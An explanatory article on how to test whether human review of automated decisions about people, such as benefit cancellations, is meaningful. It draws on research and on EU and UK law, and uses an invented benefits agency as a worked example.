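# How to Test Whether Human Oversight of Automated Decisions Is Meaningful

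## What human oversight of automated decisions is

Human oversight of automated decisions is the practice of having a person watch, check or be able to overturn what software decides about people. The decision may be whether a family keeps its housing benefit, whether a bank lends to someone, or which job applicants get an interview. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software either makes itself or recommends to a *reviewer*, a human who checks the recommendation and confirms or rejects it. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject.

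Automated decision systems don't have to use artificial intelligence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, also covers systems that only apply rules written in advance. The EDPS defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. This definition excludes anyone who watches the system without being able to intervene, or who has that ability but never looks.

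Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on human oversight, and describes it as a compromise between two conflicting goals. People want courts and welfare offices to treat similar cases alike, which software is expected to do. They also want officials to respond to individual circumstances, which software that follows fixed rules does badly, and many of the algorithms in use make a lot of mistakes. Keeping a person in the process seems to provide both consistency and flexibility. Green thinks the compromise fails, because most of the research he reviews suggests that people are bad at checking algorithms' decisions.

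### How software and a person share a decision

In the simplest arrangement there is no reviewer. A speed camera triggers a fine and nobody looks at the picture.

When a person does take part, what happens if they do nothing matters a good deal. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of involvement. With a gate, the software only recommends, so a benefit continues until a caseworker confirms that it should stop. With a switch, the software cancels the benefit on Friday unless someone has objected by Thursday. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether cancellations still go out when the caseworker is off sick, which happens only with a switch. Baum and Laux point out that an influential scale of "levels of automation" puts approval (a gate) and veto (a switch) on neighbouring steps, as if veto were only slightly more automatic, although the human's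 role has changed in kind.

Oversight also varies in how much the reviewer looks at. She may check every case, check only some (such as those the software marks as uncertain or those where a lot is at stake), or study only overall results, such as monthly error figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the usual terms for these roles. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Each role has a typical weakness. A reviewer who must approve every case starts rubber-stamping when the volume is high, one who monitors becomes less alert over time, and one who sees only totals learns late about harm to any individual.

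This vocabulary does not separate whether a person must approve decisions from whether that person examines individual cases. A manager who must release a batch of 1,000 decisions, but checks only the totals first, is a gate who sees no individual case. Timing is a further complication, since for Baum and Laux the important thing about a periodic review is whether it comes before the decisions take effect. A later review can change how the software treats next month's claimants, but it does not stop the decisions already made.

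Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather not use the word "loop" for decisions. Robotics has a real loop, in which signals travel from the sensors to a controller and commands travel back. A decision about a loan has no such return path. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed, so an organisation can advertise a human in the loop without disclosing what the human does. The paper calls this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". The phrase also has several origins. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action, and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that improves the model. Somebody who labels training examples is in the loop in that last sense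 but oversees nothing. The criticism of the phrase seems fair, but it doesn't affect the distinction between a gate and a switch, which depends on what happens without the human.

"Oversight" has a narrower and a wider sense. Baum and Laux reserve the term for people outside the process who can correct it. Green applies it to human judgment at the moment an algorithm gives its output, such as a judge's decision about whether to follow a risk score. The wider sense suits a benefits office better, because the caseworker who must confirm a recommendation is often the only person who can catch a mistake in it.

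A gate guarantees only that a person acted. Suppose a caseworker's screen shows a name, the words "stop payment" and a button marked "confirm". She can press the button without opening the file, and the system will log her name and the time just as it would if she had spent an hour reading it. Baum and Laux count even a routine sign-off like this as a gate. The EDPS describes this happening on a national scale in Australia. Between 2016 and 2019, a system known as Robodebt compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices from the differences. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many processed notices without a proper review. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, advisers at employment offices could in theory overrule an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three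 categories of support. But they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that follow a system's recommendation in this way.

### Automation bias

Targets and managers explain part of this, and psychology explains another part. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Green, drawing on earlier psychological research, separates two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she follows a model's advice to stop a claimant's benefit even though a payslip in the file shows that the model misread the claimant's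 income.

A person shows automation bias only if a machine's output takes the place of their own checking, so frequent agreement with the machine is not enough to establish it. In 2017, police officers in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. They often followed it, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of the bias. But officers who studied every file and reached the same view as the tool would have agreed with it just as often. Checking can also lapse when people don't particularly trust the machine. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps), who stop paying close attention to what they approve after too many requests.

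How strong automation bias is among people doing their own jobs is less certain than its reputation suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited paid online participants for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where professionals worked on something close to their real tasks, the evidence was much weaker or absent. The opposite mistake is common too. In an experiment that *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports, members of the general public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, in 3.9%, and both groups were more likely to turn down advice that was correct. (The experiment covered errors of commission only, so it leaves open how often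 people miss what a system fails to flag.)

The bias also varies with the task and the person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An agency that requires reviewers to write a justification for rejecting the system's output, but not for confirming it, likewise makes correction take more effort.

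### Where the word "meaningful" came from

Laws and guidelines now often ask for oversight that is "meaningful". The word entered from two directions.

One was the campaign over autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The British government had told parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. In April 2013 the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be a small technical step and could be legal. If both positions were compatible, "human control" excluded very little. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control. The organisation asked for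 "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. The operator should have adequate information about the target area and why the system suggested the target, should start the attack by a positive action, and should be accountable for the result.

Campaigners took up the phrase "meaningful human control", and many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion at a meeting of experts in May 2014. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase and warns that "meaningful" is subjective. It might refer to whether a human has enough time to step in. "Control" is also open to interpretation. Some think it requires a human to make every critical decision, while others would accept a reliable design with nobody approving individual attacks. Santoni de Sio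 and van den Hoven later tried to define the phrase more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), using two conditions they named tracking and tracing.

The other source was European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under a literal reading, an organization could avoid the restriction by having a clerk sign off on each decision. European data protection authorities ruled this out in 2018 guidance, quoted by Green, which requires the oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator took the same position on decisions that a human has merely rubber-stamped.

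So in both debates, "meaningful" was meant to prevent a token human from satisfying a demand for human involvement. It is much clearer what the word excludes than what it requires. Seven of Green's 41 documents call for meaningful human input, but none of the seven defines it precisely. UNIDIR was not troubled by the lack of a definition for weapons, arguing that the law of war works even though it also leaves "unnecessary suffering" undefined. Green accepts that a standard may properly depend on context, but objects that the policies offer no way to determine whether a particular arrangement meets it. For its briefing, the EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. This definition makes better decisions the purpose of oversight, which may also have other purposes, such as giving a claimant a hearing or letting a court establish who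 is responsible for the outcome.

### Three aims

The aim of oversight is what human involvement is meant to achieve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three ethical objections to autonomous weapons, and each has a counterpart in a welfare office. The first is that robots of the near future will make mistakes because they will not make the distinctions that the laws of war require. The second is that there may be a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person meets the conditions of knowledge and control needed to be held responsible. The third, which some people hold, is that it is wrong in itself to leave a human being's life or death to a machine, however good the machine is. Wilson and colleagues take three similar concerns (compliance, responsibility and dignity) from Eggert's work on military systems, and they recognise all three problems in health care and finance.

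Human oversight of automated decisions about people aims at error correction, accountability and dignity. To correct errors, the reviewer must tell wrong recommendations from right ones and reject the wrong ones. To be accountable, the reviewer must know enough about the decision, and have enough power over it, to give the reasons when somebody demands them. To respect a person's dignity, the reviewer must consider that person's circumstances and what they have said.

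### An invented example

The following benefits agency is fictitious, and so are all its figures.

Each month the agency's model recommends stopping benefits to 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom are still entitled to the money. No payment stops until a reviewer has confirmed the recommendation. One reviewer does this work and has 150 hours a month for it, or nine minutes a file.

Suppose reviewer A holds the post and rejects 50 of the 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 were wrong and 30 were right. Now suppose reviewer B holds it instead and receives the same files. B also rejects 50, of which 45 were wrong and 5 were right. Neither the agency nor the reviewer knows which 100 recommendations are wrong when the files arrive.

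## Deciding what the oversight is for

Whoever judges the arrangement has to decide what it is for before choosing a test. Suppose the agency has to choose between reviewer A and reviewer B. If the review exists to catch mistakes, B is better, having prevented 45 wrongful cancellations to A's 20. If it exists to give every claimant a hearing before they lose money, these figures don't help, because they don't show whether A or B ever read what a claimant had written. And if the agency wants someone who can explain a cancellation to a tribunal, A might do as well as B.

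People who call for human control often discuss who should have it and when, but much less often why. A designer who isn't told the purpose will probably add something generic, such as a person with a "confirm" button near the end of the process. Whether that person is useful depends on the problem she is there to solve.

### Where each purpose puts the human

People who call for human control over software usually want at least one of five things: safety and precision, responsibility, respect for human dignity, a say for the people affected, or public trust in the institution. The purpose determines when the human should be involved, from the system's design and purchase to its daily use, and how much of the system she needs to understand.

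If the purpose of oversight is safety and precision, people should be placed where they prevent the most harm, and only measurement can establish where that is. If engineers who test the model before its launch prevent more errors than a reviewer at the end, the agency should spend its money on the engineers. A reviewer whose job is safety doesn't need a full explanation of the model. It may be enough for her to know how it commonly fails, so that she knows when not to trust it.

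If the purpose of the oversight is to make someone responsible, there is more freedom about where in the organization that person sits. It could be whoever bought the system or whoever decided to use it in a particular office, as long as it is clear who that is. But the responsible person needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about what the system will do, because otherwise she may be able to plead ignorance when it goes wrong. Accountability in a weaker sense sometimes requires only that somebody can find out why the system made one decision and not another. A software tool can help with that, although it can't be held responsible for the decision.

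If oversight is meant to protect dignity, the human usually has to be at the last step. In war, most accounts of dignity require a human to be the final link before somebody dies. Liability doesn't require this, since the law could make the weapon's owner pay for any malfunction without proof of fault, however far the owner was from the battlefield.

Giving the people affected a say puts some of the control outside the institution. A prisoner may want to dispute the score that a parole board relies on, even if the scoring tool is precise and makes equally few mistakes for every racial group. The prisoner then needs an explanation they can use. If the purpose is public trust, the appearance of control may be enough. For example, a safety driver in an autonomous car might reassure pedestrians long after she has stopped making the car safer.

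### Nine roles and three links with fairness

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes nine roles that a regulator might want a human to play in an individual algorithmic decision. In the most familiar roles, the corrective ones, the human may catch a factual mistake, adjust a result that would suit most people but not the person concerned, or counteract a bias in the model. In a resilience role, the human takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. The human may also give reasons for the decision (a justificatory role), show respect for the person it affects (a dignitary role) or be liable for it (an accountability role).

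The remaining roles are more modest. A human can slow the process down, which Crootof and colleagues call friction, or pass information between the software and its users, which they call an interface role. A human can also be a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job, or a stand-in who is there to show that someone has done something about automation. One person often plays several roles at once, and not all of them make decisions more accurate. A regulator may knowingly accept a slower or less accurate process to serve another goal.

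Their example of what happens without error correction comes from unemployment insurance in Michigan. A system called MIDAS accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked. If no reply came, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The gap suggests that review helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still far too high.

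Crootof and colleagues want rule-makers to state the human's role because each role requires different powers. To correct errors, the human must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she needs insight into how the machine reached it, but not the power to change it. A "liability sponge", meaning someone who is there to take the blame, may need no power at all. An examiner therefore can't check every human in every process against the same list of powers.

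Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three ways people expect human oversight to promote fairness. The overseer may reduce bias and error, as when police officers check a system's analysis of airline passenger records before deciding whom to investigate. The overseer also provides someone who can be held legally liable, since software has no legal personality. Finally, the overseer may bring empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns of trouble at home, and extends the student's deadlines.

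These expectations correspond closely to error correction, accountability and dignity, but empathy and dignity are not quite the same. The teacher's conversation is valuable in this example because it leads to a fairer result, which Crootof and colleagues would count as a correction for an unusual case. Someone who cares about dignity might say the school owed the student the conversation even if the deadlines had not changed.

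### Three people at the agency

The fictional benefits agency has three more employees, each of whom does work that could reasonably be called human oversight.

The auditor doesn't review live cases. Each month she thoroughly checks a random sample of 100 of the previous month's 1,000 recommendations. In one sample she finds ten wrong recommendations, four of them because the model mistook a one-off payment of back wages for regular income. She has the engineers correct this. If her sample was typical, the correction prevents about 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations the model would otherwise make the next month. That is nearly as many as reviewer B catches by going through all 1,000 files, and the improvement should last.

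She therefore serves error correction, although she does nothing for people who lost their money last month unless the agency reopens their cases. She does not serve dignity, because she meets no claimant and studies the files only to learn about the model. She is also not much use for accountability, because although she can describe the model's faults, she did not decide to use it and confirmed none of the cancellations.

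The director did decide to use the model. She understands what it can and cannot do, knows that about one recommendation in ten is wrong, and may halt the system at any time. If a parliamentary committee asks why the agency relies on such a model, she has to answer and is able to. But she reads no files, so she cannot tell which 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and halting the system would also hold up the 900 correct ones. Her oversight serves accountability, at least for the choice to run the system, but not dignity. Her power to halt the system corrects errors only if the model becomes so bad that the agency would do better without it.

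The caseworker telephones every claimant on the list, listens for as long as they want to talk, and writes down what they say. The payment still stops, because she can't prevent it from her screen. She fails on error correction even when a claimant has proved to her that the model is wrong. She also fails on accountability, since she neither made the decision nor knows the reasons for it, though angry claimants will probably blame her. Crootof and colleagues mention a similar figure, the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only reply that the computer won't let him do anything else.

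Whether the caseworker serves dignity depends on what one thinks dignity requires. Crootof and colleagues set out a strong and a weak version of the argument for a human. In the strong version, a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane, so the caseworker succeeds. In the weak version, a human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as adding context or giving the person a chance to contest the decision. The caseworker collects context that nobody uses, so she fails. She does give claimants attention that neither the auditor nor the director gives them. But a claimant who later learns that the call could not have changed anything may feel more insulted than one who only received a letter.

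### Can one standard cover all the aims?

An influential group of researchers would resist this way of dividing things up. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main objective of oversight to be the mitigation of risk. For them, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

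- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the courses open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can deprive her of this, and so can work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
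- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might meet the other conditions and use his position to overturn the high rankings of applicants of colour.

The list is based on the idea that a person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it and she can perform that action, knows which one it is, and wants to perform it. Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because it only makes a person more likely to meet these conditions. They also accept that oversight can be more or less effective, and that how much knowledge or power is enough depends on the setting.

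Sterz and colleagues define a morally responsible person as someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. If that is right, an agency that designs its oversight properly to reduce risk also gets someone who is responsible for the result, and it doesn't need to treat error correction and accountability separately. Sterz and colleagues don't examine other objectives in detail, but at first sight they see no inherent conflict between their proposal and aims such as accuracy, accountability or human autonomy. They acknowledge that theirs is one of several possible accounts.

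Much of this is convincing. It explains why it is a bad idea to have a reviewer who cannot reject a recommendation, since she prevents no harm and does not deserve the blame for it. But how we should judge the three employees depends on which risk we have in mind.

If the risk is that the model will go on misreading back wages, the auditor meets all four conditions, so she is effective and responsible for dealing with it. If the risk is that one particular claimant wrongly loses her benefit this month, the director lacks epistemic access, because she doesn't know about the case, and the caseworker lacks causal power. If the risk is that people lose their income without anyone having listened to them, the auditor can do nothing about it, but the caseworker is effective because she has the power to prevent it, knows how to, and wants to.

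Sterz and colleagues could accept all of these verdicts, since their definitions refer to "relevant" aspects of the situation and allow for different risks. Disrespect can reasonably count as one of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes degrading outcomes among the dangers of AI systems. But with so many possible risks, "risk mitigation" is too broad to determine what an examiner should test. She still has to specify which risk she means, and that amounts to stating the aim of the oversight.

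Gaube and colleagues offer a more recent version of the same approach, but they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard is harder to meet, because a reviewer could have power, knowledge and good intentions and still not improve the decisions. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into several layers. Some overseers intervene in single outputs in real time, others retrain or redesign the system after studying many cases, and others enforce legal and contractual duties. The auditor belongs to the second group, and the director would belong to the third if she halted the model because it broke the law. Both fit the narrower sense of "oversight" that Baum and Laux prefer, which covers only people outside the process who can correct it.

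Under both accounts, the auditor and the director oversee the system, but the caseworker does not. That is reasonable if the aim is to reduce wrongful cancellations. But an agency that judged oversight only in this way could abolish the telephone calls without recording any loss.

Aims can also compete when one person could in principle serve them all. The agency's reviewer has nine minutes for each file. If she spends six on the phone with the claimant, she has three left to check the model's figures. Sometimes the call will reveal the mistake, and then the aims support each other. But if the mistake is in the payroll data, the call may leave her too little time to find it.

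In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues, including Sterz, found a different kind of conflict. They asked 274 people to watch videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations. In each situation, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left all six actions available to some participants. For others, it greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the tenth situation, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

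Participants with a single available action chose correctly more often in the first nine situations, and they decided faster. They also felt less morally responsible for the crash. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ from one another in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. So the only restriction that improved performance was the one that left no real choice. (Participants could still reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.)

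The result needs some caution because the participants were not professional overseers, nothing real was at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. The study design also more or less guaranteed the gain in accuracy, because the simulated AI never greyed out a correct action. A model that is wrong in one case out of ten would sometimes leave its overseer with only wrong options. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that whatever improves performance also preserves responsibility. Faas and colleagues conclude that the design should depend on the goal. If performance is the main reason for having a human, her limited knowledge and influence may matter less, provided that everybody knows where her responsibility ends.

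### From the aim to the evidence

Each aim needs its own criteria. The criteria for error correction are *competence*, a reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and *counterfactual impact*, the difference between outcomes with the review and outcomes without it. Accountability requires *answerability*, which means that others can ask the reviewer for the reasons for a decision and the reviewer can give them. It also requires *authority*, the recognised power to reject a recommendation and have the rejection take effect, without a penalty for using it. Dignity requires *individual attention*, which means that a human considers the particular person's circumstances and what that person has said.

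The evidence needed depends on the purpose of the oversight. An examiner can test a reviewer's competence with *seeded errors*, which are recommendations she knows are wrong and places among real cases to see whether the reviewer rejects them. This test doesn't show whether a claimant got a hearing.

| Aim | Criterion | Whom to examine | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Competence and counterfactual impact | Reviewers, and anyone who corrects the model itself, such as the auditor | Responses to seeded errors; rates of wrong decisions with and without the review |
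| Accountability | Answerability and authority | The person who is supposed to answer for the decisions, such as the director | Her reasons for a sample of decisions; what she knew about the system's limits; what happened after past rejections or halts |
| Dignity | Individual attention | Whoever hears the claimant, and whoever makes the final decision | Case notes; claimants' statements and their accounts of how the agency treated them; signs that the decision-maker considered both |

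An arrangement with several aims needs a test for each, and a good result for one aim can't make up for a bad result for another. The override rate is not a criterion because two reviewers with the same rate, such as Reviewers A and B at 5%, could perform very differently on every row.

### Unstated aims and empty ones

If nobody has stated what the oversight is for, no finding can count against it. An examiner may report that the reviewer catches few errors, and the agency can reply that she is there for accountability. If the examiner then finds that she can't explain the decisions, the agency can call her a safety check. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an automated truck with a human at the wheel. She might be there to correct the software in an emergency, to preserve a driving job, or to take the blame after a crash, and everyone involved would benefit from knowing which.

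An aim may also go unstated because another one sounds better. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they must stay to correct the software's errors. Sometimes that is true. But Crootof and colleagues point out that this argument obscures other remedies, such as requiring a better algorithm, which might prevent more errors but eliminate the jobs. They suggest that a regulator who doesn't want to prescribe a role should at least make the people who design or run a system say what they expect the human to do. The regulator could reward a well-defended statement with lighter scrutiny and fine those who refuse to give one.

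The other failure is oversight that exists only for appearance. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. Martin and Waldman, whom they cite, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the origin of the data mattered much more. An organisation therefore has some reason to want a visible human, who might make a decision more acceptable even if she contributes nothing to it. This may sometimes be harmless, as when a safety driver calms pedestrians. It is more troubling in a benefits agency, because a claimant who believes a person has checked the decision has less reason to challenge it.

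Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the organisation claims its human reviewer has and what work has gone into establishing it. At the agency, an evaluator could start with the reviewer's log. If it shows that she confirmed all 1,000 recommendations in one four-hour afternoon, she spent an average of about 14 seconds on each, which is too little time to achieve any of the aims in the table.

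## What laws and regulators ask of a reviewer, and for which aim

A law that requires an agency to employ a reviewer usually has a purpose, even if the agency has never said why it employs one. Some laws state their purpose, and when a law doesn't, an examiner can often infer it from the details of the duty it imposes.

When the human must act, what she must know, and what follows if no human is involved can all help identify the aim of a review requirement. A duty to examine each case before the decision takes effect protects the individual, whereas a duty to monitor a system over several months protects claimants as a group. If the reviewer must understand how the software fails, the aim is probably to prevent errors, and if she must consider what a claimant has said, it is probably to protect dignity. A decision made without a human may be unlawful, or the claimant may only gain a right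 to challenge it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit clearly qualifies. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

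Article 22 therefore doesn't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision before it is final. If the software has already decided, a human reviews the case only when the person affected asks. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has pointed out that the standard for a meaningful review is similar in both situations.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't explain why a human should be involved, but the European regulators' guidelines give some indication. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a tool from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the guidelines' warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". In a 2019 summary of the existing guidance, the UK's ICO said that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, must not apply it routinely, and must have the "authority and competence"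 to go against it. When a person asks for human intervention, the European guidelines call for the reviewer to thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added.

These requirements serve different aims. Authority is a criterion for accountability, although a reviewer without it can't correct errors either. The guidelines seem to use "competence" to mean that the reviewer is qualified to make the decision. A qualified reviewer may still be unable to tell the model's wrong recommendations from its right ones, so her qualifications don't show that she can correct errors. The right to express a point of view, together with the duty to consider it, comes closest to serving dignity. The right to contest a decision serves error correction, because it can expose a mistake, and accountability, because somebody must then defend the result.

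Article 22 thus has provisions relevant to every aim, but it protects people individually and does not limit the total number of wrong decisions an organisation may make. Suppose national law allowed the fictional benefits agency to stop payments automatically and gave claimants the three rights in Article 22(3). If 30 of the 100 wrongly cut-off claimants objected and a human corrected all 30 mistakes, 70 mistakes would remain, fewer than the 80 that reviewer A misses but more than the 55 that reviewer B misses. The 30 would also have gone without payments until somebody dealt with their objections.

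In the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government explained that Article 22 therefore applies if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human takes the final decision. An examiner could test for this dependence by giving two groups of reviewers the same file, one with a high score from the model and the other with a low score. If the decisions follow the score, the reviewers are contributing little judgment of their own.

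In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. The existing wording applies unless the proposal becomes law.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems to aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". These systems include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits.

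Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This division helps an examiner decide who is at fault. The agency has failed in its duty if its reviewer misses errors because nobody trained her, but the provider may be at fault if she misses them because the screen hides the claimant's income.

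The main aim of human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act is error correction, in the broad sense of preventing harm. Every ability on the article's list concerns the system and its failures, and none involves listening to the person affected. The overseer doesn't have to give reasons either. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but they must seek it from the deployer. One could still read more into the purpose of oversight, since dignity is a fundamental right in EU law.

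These duties do not yet apply to the agency. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the *National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the more pressing test for an EU agency.

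### A human within the decision or a supervisor outside it

Baum and Laux argue that the two laws call for humans in different positions. They call a human *constitutive* if no decision can be made without them, and *corrective* if the system can decide without them but they can intervene. The wording of Article 22 most naturally requires a constitutive human, because a decision isn't "solely" automated if somebody had to take part in it. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Baum and Laux take this to mean a corrective human who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and can step in to reduce its risks substantially.

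On this view, a reviewer who presses "confirm" 1,000 times a month might satisfy the wording of Article 22 without overseeing anything. A supervisor who confirms no decisions but watches the model closely and can stop it might protect claimants better.

Baum and Laux put the overseer outside the process because someone whose click it requires is part of it. She has an interest in keeping it running and may lose the distance she needs to criticise it. She may also come to think through the system, so Baum and Laux ask whether she could have formed the same judgment by independent means. In their example, a clinician has overseen a warning system in an intensive care unit for so long that she has learned from it what a patient in danger looks like. Even when she overrules the system, she uses concepts she learned from it. Something similar could happen to a reviewer who learned what a suspicious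 claim looks like from the model she is supposed to check.

The contrast between the two articles is less sharp in practice. Regulators already reject token human approval under Article 22, whatever its wording alone would allow. Article 14 lists the ability to disregard or reverse an output in a particular situation, and a reviewer whose confirmation is required for every recommendation can have that ability. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the AI Act's own terms. They accept that one person may hold both positions, and treat this as a design problem. The organisation can add an independent person who looks at patterns across many cases, or show the reviewer where her judgments differ from an independent benchmark. Their argument explains why one human might pass under one law and fail under the other, but it doesn't oblige the agency to hire a second person.

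The agency's auditor corrects only future decisions, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous oversight. They also describe an anticipatory kind, in which someone sets limits in advance and revises them after seeing how the system behaves. The agency might block the model from recommending that payments stop for anyone in hospital. Both kinds can prevent a lot of harm, but Article 22 is about human involvement in the individual decision, which neither provides.

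### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The word "meaningful" is now in the statute, because Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

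The old rule prohibited such decisions with some exceptions, but the Act now generally allows them with safeguards. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In most cases, a finding that a review is not meaningful therefore no longer makes the decision unlawful in itself, but it does mean that the organisation owes the person those safeguards.

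In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO explains how it interprets the new test. The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should be able to influence that outcome. She should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. She should also take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

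The reviewer should do all this for every decision. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

These criteria are mostly about the conditions of the review rather than its results. Reviewer A could meet them if she has the right training and powers and reads each file, even though she catches only 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations. The auditor would not meet them, however many wrong recommendations her corrections prevent.

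The ICO (2026) consulted on the guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and its website still presented the text as a draft in June. Anyone who relies on it should check whether a final version has replaced it. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can only recommend legislation, so its report did not change any reviewer's duties.

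### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO had already looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools, many of which give each applicant a "fit" score. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, reports that most employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants, and it concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

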